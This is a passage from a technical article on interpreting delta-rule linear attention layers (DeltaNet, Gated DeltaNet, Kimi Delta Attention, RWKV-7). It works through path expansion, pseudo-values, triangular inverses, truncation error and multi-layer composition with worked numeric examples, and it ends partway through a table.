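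At this distance, short chains are enough to approximate the weight. Relative to the direct chain, chains through one key contribute -1 on average, those through two keys 0.50, those through three -0.16 and those through four about 0.04. After 1,000 tokens, the expected weight has fallen to 0.0004 of the direct chain, but chains through seven keys alone contribute about -345 times the direct chain. The short-chain approximation breaks down at distances of several times the head's dimension. Real keys are not random, and the approximation would break down at shorter distances if their overlaps were larger on average.

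The cancellation also limits what a single chain can explain. In the three-token example, the chain through k_2 has a value of -0.48, but token 1 has no effect on the output. Calling that chain important would be misleading without mentioning the chain that cancels it.

### Why the order of the keys matters

In the table above, swapping two keys changed one of the four chains. To see why, multiply two transition matrices in both orders, with β and k belonging to one token and β' and k' to the other:

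M M' = I - β k k^T - β' k' k'^T + β β' (k^T k') k k'^T

M' M = I - β k k^T - β' k' k'^T + β β' (k^T k') k' k^T

The first three terms agree, which means that chains through only one of the two keys do not depend on which comes first. Only the last term, which belongs to chains through both keys, is different. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the difference stated earlier, called the commutator:

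M M' - M' M = β β' (k^T k') (k k'^T - k' k^T)

The commutator of two transitions vanishes when their keys are orthogonal, because no chain can pass directly between them, and when their keys are parallel, because the chains through both keys are the same in either order.

The size of the commutator follows from the angle θ between the keys. The first bracket equals cos θ. The second is a rotation by 90 degrees in the plane of the two keys, multiplied by sin θ, and it sends everything outside this plane to zero. The largest factor by which the commutator can stretch a vector is therefore

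β β' |cos θ sin θ| = ½ β β' |sin 2θ|

The difference between the two orders is largest when the keys are 45 or 135 degrees apart, where it reaches half the product of the write strengths. At 45 degrees, the keys overlap enough for one correction to affect the other, but the corrections still point in different directions. If both write strengths are 2, the matrices are reflections, and one order rotates the plane containing the keys by 90 degrees while the other rotates it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

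In the worked example, the overlap of k_2 and k_3 is 0.8 and the sine of the angle between them is 0.6, so the commutator has size 0.48. Token 1 and the query happen to lie in the directions where the commutator has its largest effect, so the swap changes a_(3,1) by the full 0.48. For most writes and queries, the change is smaller.

By the same formula, a single swap usually has little effect when the keys are spread out. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.09, which makes the commutator about as small. But a passage of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs of keys, and rearranging the whole passage can reverse the order of every pair. With diagonal decays, no such rearrangement would change the weight of an earlier write.

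### How gates change the links

The later layers in this family add gates to the delta rule, but each transition is still a diagonal matrix minus one outer product. Multiplying out gives the same number of chains as before, with the diagonal matrix in place of the identity, but the links in the chains are different. DeltaProduct composes several delta-rule transitions per token, so it has more factors and therefore more chains.

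The table gives each update with the state written as a values-by-keys matrix. It also gives the link from token j to the next token l in the chain, including any gate that token l applies. D_t is the diagonal matrix of token t's decays, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

| Layer | Update | Link from token j to token l |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | S_t = S_(t-1) (I - β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T | β_l k_j^T k_l |
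| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I - β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T | β_l (α_(j+1) … α_l) k_j^T k_l |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S_t = S_(t-1) D_t (I - β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T | β_l k_j^T D_(j+1) … D_l k_l |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | S_t = S_(t-1) D_t (I - e_t k_t^T) + z_t k_t^T | k_j^T D_(j+1) … D_l e_l |
| RWKV-7 | S_t = S_(t-1) (D_t - κ_t (η_t ⊙ κ_t)^T) + v_t k̃_t^T | (η_j ⊙ κ_j)^T D_(j+1) … D_(l-1) κ_l |

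**Gated DeltaNet.** The decay that Yang and colleagues added to DeltaNet is a scalar, so it commutes with all the matrices. Each link is multiplied by the decays of the tokens it spans, and the links of a chain together span every token from i + 1 to t. Every chain between i and t is therefore multiplied by the same factor, α_(i+1) … α_t, whichever keys it passes through. The decay weakens distant writes but preserves the relative sizes of their chains, so all the cancellations remain. If tokens 2 and 3 in the worked example have decays of 0.9 and 0.5, the two nonzero chains shrink from -0.48 and 0.48 to -0.216 and 0.216, and their sum is still zero.

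**Kimi Delta Attention.** Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced this layer, and *Complex KDA* (2026) lists further models that have since adopted it, among them ones from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI. Its decays differ between channels, so they cannot move past the outer products and stay inside the links:

k_j^T D_(j+1) … D_l k_l = Σ_c k_(j,c) k_(l,c) α_(j+1,c) … α_(l,c)

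This is the effective attention weight of a layer with diagonal decays, with the key of token l in place of the query. A chain in Kimi Delta Attention is thus a product of such weights. The product of decays includes those of token l itself because the layer decays the state before it reads the old value, as the notation of Cerruti and colleagues shows.

How much a chain decays depends on where and when its corrections move the value. Suppose tokens 2 and 3 of the worked example have the decays used earlier for the diagonal case, (0.5, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.5). In the original order, the chain through (0.6, 0.8) alone shrinks from -0.48 to -0.12, a quarter of its size. Token 2's decay multiplies v_1 by 0.5 in channel 1, then its correction places a negative copy in channel 2, where token 3's decay multiplies it by another 0.5. After the swap, the chain shrinks only to -0.192, or 40% of its size,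 because the correction comes at the last token and v_1 is in channel 1 for both decays, 0.5 and 0.8.

Channel-wise decay can also make a link nonzero when it would otherwise be zero. The keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, -0.6) are orthogonal, but if the first channel decays by 0.5 between them and the second not at all, their overlap becomes 0.24 - 0.48 = -0.24. Two transitions with orthogonal keys therefore may not commute. Order also matters within a single token, because D_t and I - β_t k_t k_t^T commute only if the decay is the same in every channel where the key is nonzero. Channel-wise decay also generally makes the transition asymmetric, which *Complex KDA* notes a scalar gate cannot do.

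Position encoding partly motivated these gates. Rotary position embeddings, which many transformers use to represent token order, also place a product of matrices between a key and a query. The matrices rotate fixed pairs of dimensions, each pair at its own speed. These rotations commute, and their product depends only on the distance between the tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe the gated delta rule as a position encoding of the same multiplicative form, except that its matrices depend on the data and need not preserve vector lengths. They argue that a single decay per head lacks the variety that rotary embeddings get from their different speeds, and that one decay per channel restores it. With rotary embeddings, the effect of distance does not depend on which words lie in between, a property the delta rule gives up.

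**Gated DeltaNet-2.** All the layers so far read old content and subtract along the same direction. *Gated DeltaNet-2* instead reads along e_t, the key scaled by the erase gate, and subtracts the result along k_t. A chain now arrives at a token through e_t and leaves it through k_t, so links have a direction.

For instance, suppose there is no decay and a token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the erase gate (0, 1), so its reading direction is (0, 0.8). An earlier token with the key (1, 0) has no link to it, although their keys overlap by 0.6. If the order is reversed and the token with the key (1, 0) has its erase gate fully open, the link is 0.6. In DeltaNet with equal write strengths, the link would be the same in both orders.

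The write gate complicates path expansion less, because it only replaces v_t with a scaled value, z_t. With frozen gates, token i still has a single weight, but the weight now applies to z_i and has no leading factor β_i.

With separate directions, however, the matrix I - e_t k_t^T can lengthen vectors, by up to 12% in the example just given. The decay may offset this, but the form of the matrices no longer guarantees the limit on the total weight that held for DeltaNet. When every entry of both gates equals β_t, the layer reduces to Kimi Delta Attention and the limit holds again.

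*Gated DeltaNet-2* also contains a change of variables that simplifies the expansion. This change divides each key by γ_t, the vector of accumulated decays up to token t, and multiplies each reading direction and each query by γ_t. As long as no decay is zero, the links become plain dot products of these rescaled vectors, and the recurrence becomes a delta rule without decay. The same change of variables works for Kimi Delta Attention. Channel-wise decay therefore changes only the vectors in the expansion, not its structure. Over long stretches of tokens, the division can cause numerical problems because the accumulated decays become very small.

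**RWKV-7.** *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three directions. The layer reads along a unit-length removal key κ_t, subtracts along η_t ⊙ κ_t, where η_t holds a separate rate between 0 and 1 for each channel, and writes the new value under a replacement key k̃_t. Its gate therefore acts on the subtraction side, whereas Gated DeltaNet-2's acts on the reading side. The link in the table applies between two removal keys. The first link of a chain starts from the write, so it has k̃_i in place of η_j ⊙ κ_j. The last link ends in the receptance, RWKV-7's counterpart of the query, and includes the decays up to token t.

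The decays in a link stop at token l - 1. At token l, each term of the expansion takes either the diagonal matrix or the outer product, and in RWKV-7 the outer product contains no decay. Peng and colleagues write the same transition as an erase step followed by a decay, whereas Kimi Delta Attention applies the decay first. They also point out that the transition matrix is no longer a Householder matrix but a scaled approximation of one.

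RWKV-7 derives both of a token's keys from the same vector but scales the channels of each differently. The removal key uses a learned multiplier whose entries range from about -5.3 to 9.4 in practice, so some channels change sign. As a result, a token may fail to erase what an identical earlier token wrote. For example, the replacement key (0.6, 0.8) and the removal key (0.6, -0.8) have an overlap of -0.28. With no decay and all rates at 1, the erase step at the token's second appearance reduces what a query for (0.6, 0.8) returns of the old value by the square of this overlap, or about 8%. DeltaNet at full write strength would remove all of it. An analyst of RWKV-7 therefore needs two tables of key overlaps, one for links from writes to removals and another for links between removals, instead of a single table for one kind of key. After reading the state and normalizing the result, the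 layer also adds a bonus for the current token, which is one more direct path outside the chains.

These separate directions have a computational cost, which gives designers a reason to keep the simpler form. By tying both sides of the outer product to the key, Zhang and colleagues made the core computation nearly twice as fast as the general version at a length of 64,000 tokens. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FG²-GDN*, wanted a separate write strength for each channel without losing this advantage. Multiplying only one side by a vector of strengths would have untied the two directions, as in RWKV-7. They therefore multiplied the key by the square roots of the strengths and used the scaled key on both sides:

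S_t = S_(t-1) D_t (I - k̂_t k̂_t^T) + v̂_t k̂_t^T,  k̂_t = √β_t ⊙ k_t,  v̂_t = √β_t ⊙ v_t

The links have the same form as in Kimi Delta Attention, with k̂ in place of k and no separate β. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 53.95% accuracy on seven commonsense tests with this layer and 53.19% with Kimi Delta Attention. Sun and colleagues trained each model only once, so the difference may be noise, but there is no sign here that keeping a single direction per token made the model worse.

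## Summing the chains without listing them

The number of chains between a write and a query doubles with every token, but the work of computing their sum does not. The intermediate quantities in this computation are also easier to interpret than the chains.

### Pseudo-values

Write u_t for the correction that DeltaNet adds to the state under k_t, which is β_t times the difference between v_t and what the layer reads there. The state is then the sum of everything the layer has added so far:

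S_t = Σ_(i≤t) u_i k_i^T

This is the memory of additive linear attention with u_i in place of v_i, and Yang and colleagues call u_i a pseudo-value. Reading this state under k_t gives Σ_(i<t) u_i (k_i^T k_t), so

u_t = β_t (v_t - Σ_(i<t) u_i (k_i^T k_t))

The formula contains no product of matrices. Each pseudo-value needs only the earlier ones and the overlaps of its key with earlier keys. In the three-token example, with keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) and full write strength,

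u_1 = v_1

u_2 = v_2 - 0.6 v_1

u_3 = v_3 - 0.8 u_2 = v_3 - 0.8 v_2 + 0.48 v_1

The query (0, 1) overlaps with the three keys by 0, 0.8 and 1, so the output is 0.8 u_2 + u_3, which equals v_3, as before. The correction at token 2 leaves a negative copy of v_1 in u_2, the term -0.6 v_1, and the 0.48 v_1 in u_3 corrects that copy. Token 3 uses u_2, which already contains the sum of all chains that end at token 2, so there is no need to trace them again.

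### The attention table as a triangular inverse

Stack the keys, queries, values and pseudo-values of a text as the rows of matrices K, Q, V and U. The equations for all the pseudo-values then form one linear system:

(I + L) U = diag(β) V,  L = tril(diag(β) K K^T, -1)

Here tril(·, -1) keeps the entries below the diagonal and sets the others to zero, so row r and column i of L contain β_r k_r^T k_i for every earlier token i. Solving the system gives

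U = T V,  T = (I + L)^(-1) diag(β)

The entry T_(r,i) is the coefficient of v_i in u_r. In the example, the rows of T are (1, 0, 0), (-0.6, 1, 0) and (0.48, -0.8, 1). A query reads pseudo-values with the weights of additive linear attention, so the full table of effective attention weights is

A = (QK^T ⊙ M) T

where the causal mask M has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. (This M without a subscript is not a transition matrix.) The left factor is the table that additive linear attention would use, and T contains the effect of all the corrections.

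Adding gates does not change this structure. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) lists the corresponding systems for Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2, in which decayed links replace the plain overlaps. The derivation is the same when write strengths go up to 2.

The same recursion also compresses products of transition matrices. Write P_(i..j) for the product M_i … M_j, or the identity if the range is empty. Then

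P_(1..t) = I - Σ_(r≤t) w_r k_r^T,  w_r = β_r (k_r - Σ_(s<r) w_s (k_s^T k_r))

This is the WY representation, and its vectors w_r are pseudo-values computed from keys instead of values. Yang and colleagues use it to train on chunks of usually 64 or 128 tokens. The state at the end of a chunk is the state at its start times the chunk's product P, plus the chunk's own writes. Training code therefore computes T for each chunk and never for a whole text, since the number of operations in the inverse grows with the cube of the length. An analyst can reuse this T for paths within a chunk. A path that spans several chunks also includes one product P for each chunk it crosses.

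For a single query there is a cheaper way that needs no inverse. Start with p = q_t and go backwards through the text from token t. At each token i, record

a_(t,i) = β_i k_i^T p

and then replace p with p - a_(t,i) k_i, which is the same as multiplying it by M_i. For 1,000 tokens and 128 dimensions, this takes about 256,000 multiplications. In the example with tokens 2 and 3 swapped, the latest key, (0.6, 0.8), gets a weight of 0.8 and leaves p = (-0.48, 0.36). The next key, (0, 1), gets 0.36, and the first gets the remaining -0.48.

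The sweep also limits how many tokens can matter at once. With keys of length one and write strengths of at most 1, each step reduces the squared length of p by at least the square of the weight just recorded. If the query has length one, the squares of all its weights therefore add up to at most 1:

Σ_i a_(t,i)² ≤ 1

So no more than 100 tokens can have an absolute weight of 0.1 or more, however long the text is. Additive linear attention has no such limit, because a thousand tokens whose keys equal the query would each get a weight of 1. Decays only shorten p, so the limit also holds for Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. The limit applies to the weights, not to the values they multiply, and many small weights can still add up to a large effect.

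### Sorting the sum by length

The matrix L has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so each multiplication by L moves at least one token forward, and for a text of n tokens the n-th power of L is zero. The inverse is therefore a finite series:

(I + L)^(-1) = I - L + L² - L³ + … ± L^(n-1)

Each entry of L^m sums over all paths of m forward steps from one token to a later one. In A, the L^m term contains exactly the chains that pass through m keys between the write and the query. Truncating the series after a few powers therefore ignores the longer chains.

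How much this can lose depends on the overlaps. Suppose that no link in a chain exceeds ε in size and that all write strengths are at most 1. A chain through m keys has m + 1 links, so its size is at most ε^(m+1). Adding up all chains gives

ε Σ_m C(t-i, m) ε^m = ε (1 + ε)^(t-i)

where C(t-i, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the t - i tokens. Take ε = 1/√128, or about 0.088, the typical overlap of two random directions in 128 dimensions:

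| Distance t - i | Number of chains | Limit on the sum of their absolute values | Limit on the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,048 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 20 | 1 |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4,500 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^301 | 5 × 10^35 | 1 |

The last column is the limit given earlier for keys and queries of length one. The gap between the last two columns is how much cancellation the assumptions allow. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, positive and negative chains could each add up to more than 10^35 and still leave a weight below 1. To guarantee an error below 0.01 at this distance, we would have to keep chains through more than 200 keys.

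These limits assume that every link has its largest possible size, but in a real text most links are smaller. However, ε = 0.088 is a generous assumption for 1,000 keys, because any 1,000 unit vectors in 128 dimensions include two that overlap by at least 0.083 in absolute value (the Welch bound from coding theory).

Short chains are sufficient when the distance times ε is around 1 or less. At 11 tokens, the direct chain and the chains through one or two keys make up 67 of the 2,048 chains, and they give the weight to within 0.012. Decay extends this range, at least for absolute error. If a Gated DeltaNet head also multiplies its state by 0.9 at every token, dropping all chains through two or more keys changes the weight by at most about 0.034 at any distance. The relative error can still be large at long distances, because the direct chain has decayed too.

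### Truncation in trained models

Engineers have also tested truncation as a way to save time, because the triangular inverse takes up much of a Gated DeltaNet layer's running time and a short series would be faster on the matrix-multiplication hardware in phones. *When Good Enough Is Optimal* (2026), from Qualcomm AI Research, examines truncation in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 with chunks of 64 tokens. The series typically needed more than 20 terms to reach 99% of the inverse's power. In one 64-token matrix, the largest entry was 978 when the series was cut off after the third power and 16,216 when it was cut off after the fourth.

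The correct entries are far smaller. Sobczyk, Gottardo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers*, proved that every entry of (I + L)^(-1) lies between -1 and 1 for DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, provided that keys have length one and write strengths do not exceed 1. For DeltaNet the reason is short. Below the diagonal, the entry in row r and column i equals

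-β_r k_i^T P_(i+1..r-1) k_r

and a product of transition matrices can't stretch one unit vector enough for its overlap with another to exceed 1.

So the cancellation does occur in at least some heads, and even at distances below 64 tokens it can involve numbers in the thousands. The two maxima also indicate how large the links were. The first and last tokens of a 64-token chunk are connected by 1,891 three-step routes and 37,820 four-step routes. If all links were equal, each would have to be about 0.8 to produce either maximum. This is an extreme case, chosen for its size, but it shows that a trained head can write under nearly the same key for a whole chunk.

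Adding the powers one by one can also be inaccurate. Large terms should cancel to leave a small result, but at limited precision their rounding errors can be larger than that result. Sobczyk and colleagues class only one of the methods they compare as unstable, the one that builds this series by repeatedly squaring L. In Qwen3.6, an unstable inversion reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 76.1% to 0.2%. Solving for one token at a time avoids the problem, because each step uses sums in which the large terms have already cancelled.

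*When Good Enough Is Optimal* repairs a short series to make it usable. A chain through more than three keys needs more than three tokens, so a series cut off after the third power is exact for tokens up to three positions apart. The method keeps those entries, discards the more distant ones and reconstructs them from the remaining error. The repaired inverse left the perplexity of the Qwen3.5 models unchanged, at 8.21 for the 9-billion-parameter model. This is of little help to an analyst because the repair restores the long chains.

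### How much keys overlap

Whether short chains are enough in a typical head depends on how spread out its keys are. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) measures this spread with the participation ratio of the keys, (Σ λ)² / Σ λ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The ratio is roughly the number of dimensions the keys use. Averaged over heads and layers, it was 16.1 for a trained Gated DeltaNet-2 model and 11.6 for one with Kimi Delta Attention.

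A participation ratio of n implies that the root-mean-square overlap of two randomly chosen keys is at least 1/√(n+1), regardless of the keys' mean. The two models therefore had typical overlaps of at least 0.24 and 0.28, about three times the value for random directions in 128 dimensions. At an overlap of 0.25, the chains through a single key can together match the direct chain after only four tokens. Even if the keys were independent and spread evenly over 16 dimensions, the short-chain approximation would break down at about an eighth of the distance it reaches in 128 dimensions.

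Repeated words do not seem to account for much of this overlap. In synthetic tests that placed the same word after different prefixes, the changed token was close enough to affect the word's key through the short convolution. In the Gated DeltaNet-2 model, the average cosine similarity between keys of the same word was only 0.057 higher than between keys of different words. In the other model, it was 0.040 higher. A likelier source is some component that many keys share. The SiLU function that DeltaNet applies to its keys would produce one, since its output never falls below about -0.28 but has no upper limit. If its inputs were independent and standard normal, two keys would overlap by about 0.12 on average. Positive overlaps also make the cancellation systematic, because the sign of a chain then depends only on how many keys it passes through.

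Distinctive tokens may be easier to analyze than this average indicates. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) describes a test that hid one unusual sentence among about 120 filler sentences. In a Gated DeltaNet model with 500 million parameters, keys from the unusual sentence had a smaller share of their energy in the 16 most heavily used directions than keys from the filler did. The share was lower in every layer, by 0.209 on average. Filler tokens would therefore mostly correct each other and have weaker links to the sentence that a later query has to find.

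*Preconditioned DeltaNet* reports that, in one layer of a pretrained DeltaNet with 340 million parameters, the main directions of the keys lie fairly close to the coordinate axes. This does not make the transitions diagonal, because that would require each key to lie along an axis, and a key can be spread over several coordinates even when the coordinates are uncorrelated across the text.

None of these figures shows how overlaps, multiplied by write strengths and decays, are distributed over distances and heads. That distribution would determine where short chains are enough. The averages suggest that short chains are often not enough beyond a few dozen tokens, at least in heads with slow decay.

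### The effect of one erasure

A more useful unit than the single chain is the effect of one token's erasure. At token j, the layer reads the state under k_j, and v_i appears in the result with some weight r_(j,i). The layer then adds β_j times the difference between v_j and this result. Whatever weight a later query gives to v_j, it therefore also gives to the subtracted result. So the erasure at token j lowers the weight of v_i at token t by

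r_(j,i) a_(t,j) = β_i β_j (k_i^T P_(i+1..j-1) k_j) (k_j^T P_(j+1..t) q_t)

In this erasure term, token i writes, token j erases and token t reads. If we replace the transition matrix of token j with the identity but leave its write and everything else unchanged, the weight a_(t,i) rises by exactly this term. The term is the net sum, after cancellation, of all chains that pass through j, which are half of all the chains from i to t.

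The term is a product of two effective attention weights, so it has the same form as a virtual attention head in a two-layer transformer, where one token reads from a second that has read from a third. Here both reads happen within one layer, and the result enters with a minus sign. An analyst can look up both factors in the tables T and A, since r_(j,i) equals -T_(j,i)/β_j for any token j with a nonzero write strength. In layers with decays, the products include the decays, and the intervention removes only the outer product.

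A query after 1,000 tokens has 499,500 such terms, one for each pair of a write and a later erasure, but few of them can be large. The limit on the sum of squares applies to both the weights a_(t,j) of the query and the weights r_(j,i) of each reading, so the squares of all the query's erasure terms add up to at most 1. At most 100 of the terms can therefore reach 0.1 in size. There is no such guaranteed limit on the number of large individual chains.

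In the three-token example, the erasure at token 2 has a term of zero for the path from token 1, but it does leave a negative copy of v_1 in the state. Token 3 removes that copy from the direction of the query, so the output would be the same without the erasure at token 2. The term for token 3 is -0.48. Without the erasure at token 3, v_1 would have a weight of -0.48 instead of 0.

Erasure terms do not add up to the total change in a weight, because a chain through three keys is counted in three terms. They can also miss an effect that several tokens share. If ten tokens in a row overwrite the same key at full write strength, each has an erasure term of zero, since the other nine would have erased the old value anyway. Only removing all ten erasures at once reveals the effect.

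A small change to the formula gives a sum that does add up. Leave out the transitions after token j, so that the last factor is simply k_j^T q_t:

a_(t,i) = β_i k_i^T q_t - Σ_(j=i+1…t) β_j r_(j,i) (k_j^T q_t)

This tracks the weight that v_i would have if the final query were applied after each token. In the example, the weight goes from 0 to -0.48 at token 2 and back to 0 at token 3. With ten identical keys, the first overwrite gets all the credit. The multiplication by T already sums these terms, so they require no extra computation. They describe the history of a stored value, whereas erasure terms describe what the output would lose without a particular erasure, and the two differ for token 2 in the example.

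### Related constructions in attention

Two designs move parts of this calculation into attention layers that keep every past token. *PaTH Attention* (2025) uses a product of Householder-like matrices as a position encoding. The score between a key and a query is k_i^T P_(i+1..t) q_t. The layer builds each matrix in P from a separate vector w_s, which it computes from token s, instead of from the key. A softmax then turns the scores into weights.

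The score in PaTH expands into chains as before, with links between keys, w vectors and queries. Because the chains' contributions add up in the exponent, each chain multiplies a token's weight by a factor instead of adding to it, and no weight can be negative. Complete erasure, which reduces a token's weight to zero in DeltaNet, reduces only its score to zero in PaTH. The token then has the same weight as any other whose key is orthogonal to the query.

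The derivation of PaTH also includes a way to get the product of transitions over any stretch of text from the inverse for the whole text, by masking out the tokens before and after the stretch. Both products in an erasure term therefore come from a single inverse.

DeltaFormer, which Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, introduced, starts from the pseudo-values instead:

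u_t = α_t v_t - β_t Σ_(i<t) κ_1(k_i, w_t) u_i,  o_t = Σ_(i≤t) κ_2(k_i, q_t) u_i

The kernels κ_1 and κ_2 measure how similar two vectors are, α_t and β_t are gates, and w_t is a vector for reading old content. The model is DeltaNet when both kernels are dot products, w_t = k_t, and the gates are equal. In general, the chains have the same form as before, but their links are values of κ_1, except for the final link to the query, which is a value of κ_2.

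The choice of κ_1 therefore determines how many chains there are to read. With an unnormalized exponential, even orthogonal keys have a link of 1, so no chain vanishes. Zhong and colleagues also tried rounding the dot product to two decimal places, which removes only the links between keys that overlap by less than 0.005. In a test of tracking objects as they swap places, the plain dot product did much worse than the rounded one once there were more objects than the 128 key dimensions, and they attribute the difference to the nonlinearity of rounding. The rounding changes little for path expansion, since a chain can still connect tokens with quite different keys. Zhong and colleagues also warn that small errors in the kernel values can grow when the layer computes the pseudo-values, and the proof that DeltaNet's inverse stays between -1 and 1 does not cover arbitrary kernels.

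## What can still be read from the weights across layers

The expansion so far has covered a single head. A language model stacks dozens of layers, and its later heads read what earlier heads wrote. If the keys are frozen, an analyst can still write such a stack as a sum of paths through heads, as for a transformer. It is much harder to explain from the weights alone which positions a delta-rule head reads from, and harder still when earlier layers help compute the keys.

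### Paths through heads

Take a stack of delta-rule layers without MLPs, and suppose for now that each head's values are a plain linear projection of the residual stream. Once the keys, queries, write strengths and gates are frozen, head h consists of a fixed table A^h of effective attention weights and its output-value matrix W_OV^h. If X holds the residual stream at all positions, the layer turns it into

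(Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) X

Elhage and colleagues use the same factor for a transformer layer, and the expansion works the same way whether the table comes from a triangular inverse or a softmax. A stack of L layers is a product of L such factors. Multiplying it out means choosing either the identity or one of the H heads in each layer. That gives 1 + H choices per layer and (1 + H)^L paths in total, the same number as in an attention-only transformer of the same shape. A path through two heads is again a virtual attention head, with the table A^(h2) A^(h1) and the weight matrix W_OV^(h2) W_OV^(h1).

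The smallest interesting case has two layers with one head each, and therefore four paths. Let both heads have this table for a text of three tokens:

| Reading token | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | -0.48 | 0.36 | 0.8 |

A DeltaNet head with full write strength produces this table from the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the queries (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The last row is the earlier example with tokens 2 and 3 swapped.

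How does token 1 affect token 3? The direct path contributes nothing, because it never changes position. Each path through a single head has a weight of -0.48. The path through both heads adds up three routes, one for each token where the information can be between the two layers. The route by way of token 1 contributes -0.48 × 1 = -0.48, the route by way of token 2 contributes 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the route by way of token 3 contributes 0.8 × (-0.48) = -0.384. Together, the paths add this to the residual stream at token 3:

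-0.48 W_OV^(1) x_1 - 0.48 W_OV^(2) x_1 - 0.648 W_OV^(2) W_OV^(1) x_1

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one in each row, and the product of two such tables has the same properties. In a transformer, a head whose output-value matrix copies tokens therefore always makes the tokens it attends to more likely. In a delta-rule head, the same matrix makes a token less likely if its weight is negative. To identify copying heads there, an analyst needs the signs in the table as well as the eigenvalue statistic that Elhage and colleagues use.

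As in a transformer, there are too many paths to examine one by one. A network with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer has about 3.4 × 10^29. Elhage and colleagues measure the paths in groups, according to how many heads they pass through. They run the model once and record the attention tables. In the second run they save each head's output but add zeros to the residual stream in its place, so that only the direct path reaches the prediction. In each further run they add the outputs saved in the previous run, which lets through paths with one more head. The differences in loss between runs measure how much each group matters.

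This procedure also works for delta-rule layers, and it doesn't require the tables. Recording the keys, queries and gates and rerunning the recurrence on different values is enough.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) avoids long paths by tracing influence only between features in adjacent layers, so no connection passes through more than one head. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of interpretable features, trained on the residual stream at every layer. Delta-rule layers with frozen keys would also allow this tracing, because each head's contribution is again an attention weight times a fixed linear map.

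### The key-key matrix

A transformer's attention score, x_t^T W_QK x_i, is bilinear (linear in each vector separately), and the same matrix W_QK applies to every pair of tokens in every text.

For DeltaNet, start with a simplified layer that has linear keys and queries, k_j = W_K x_j and q_t = W_Q x_t, no normalization, and fixed write strengths. A chain from token i through tokens j_1, …, j_m to the query is then

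(-1)^m β_i β_(j_1) … β_(j_m) (x_i^T W_KK x_(j_1)) (x_(j_1)^T W_KK x_(j_2)) … (x_(j_m)^T W_QK^T x_t)

with a matrix that has no counterpart in a transformer:

W_KK = W_K^T W_K

This key-key matrix determines which tokens erase which. It appears once for every link between two keys, while the query-key matrix appears only in the last link. Each key in the middle of a chain occurs twice because it belongs to two links.

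The weight a_(t,i) is therefore a polynomial in the residual stream. It is linear in the key of token i, linear in the query, and quadratic in the key of each of the t - i tokens after i, so its total degree is 2(t-i) + 2. At a distance of 1,000 tokens the degree is 2,002, whereas in additive linear attention it is 2 at every distance.

The two matrices contain everything needed to compute the weights. For a first layer, multiplying W_KK by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table of overlaps between words. These overlaps are fixed, but the weights change with the text. In the earlier three-token example, swapping the last two keys changed the weight of the first token from 0 to -0.48, and a table with one entry per pair of words can't hold both values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible contexts for each pair when just two words separate them.

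W_KK is also restricted in what it can express, which makes it easier to read than W_QK. It is symmetric, so two words with overlapping keys erase each other's content, and only their write strengths can make one erase more than the other. If keys have length one, every word overlaps with itself by exactly 1, so a first layer without convolutions cannot store separate values for two occurrences of the same word unless the write strength is low. Large overlaps also come in groups. If one such key overlaps with a second by 0.9 and the second with a third by 0.9, the first and third must overlap by at least 0.62. An analyst can therefore look for clusters of words that overwrite each other. This applies to DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and, apart from its decays, Kimi Delta Attention. In layers that read and subtract along different directions, such as RWKV-7, the key-key matrix need not be symmetric.

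Leaving out the key-key matrix gives a formula with one matrix, but for a different layer. TransformerLens does this in its function for effective attention in Gated DeltaNet. According to the page for its *gated_delta_net module*, the function multiplies q_t^T k_i by β_i and by the decays between the two tokens, which gives only the direct chain. For the last row of the table above, it would give 0, 1 and 0.8 instead of -0.48, 0.36 and 0.8. The page warns that the function uses keys and queries from before normalization, but it also states the recurrence without the erasing term. The similar formula in TransformerLens' *ssm2_mixer module* has the correct form for Mamba-2, because only decay comes between a write and a query there.

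### When an earlier layer changes a later key

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can feed a later one: through the later head's values (V-composition), queries (Q-composition) or keys (K-composition). V-composition produces the paths through two heads described above. Q-composition works much as in a transformer, because a query affects only its own row of the table. K-composition is different, because a DeltaNet key is the address under which the layer stores the token's value and also determines what the token erases.

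Suppose that an earlier layer changes the key of token j from k to k', while everything else stays the same. The transition matrix of token j changes by β_j (k k^T - k' k'^T), so for every earlier token i and every query from j onwards, the weight changes by

β_i β_j [ (k_i^T P k)(k^T P' q_t) - (k_i^T P k')(k'^T P' q_t) ]

where P is the product of the transitions between i and j, and P' the product of those after j up to t. The first part is the old erasure term of token j and the second is the new one. In other words, the weight rises by what the token used to erase and falls by what it erases now.

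In the two-layer example, let the first layer move the second layer's key for token 2 from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.6). This changes four of the six entries in the second layer's table:

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Token 2 reading token 1 | 0.6 | -0.168 |
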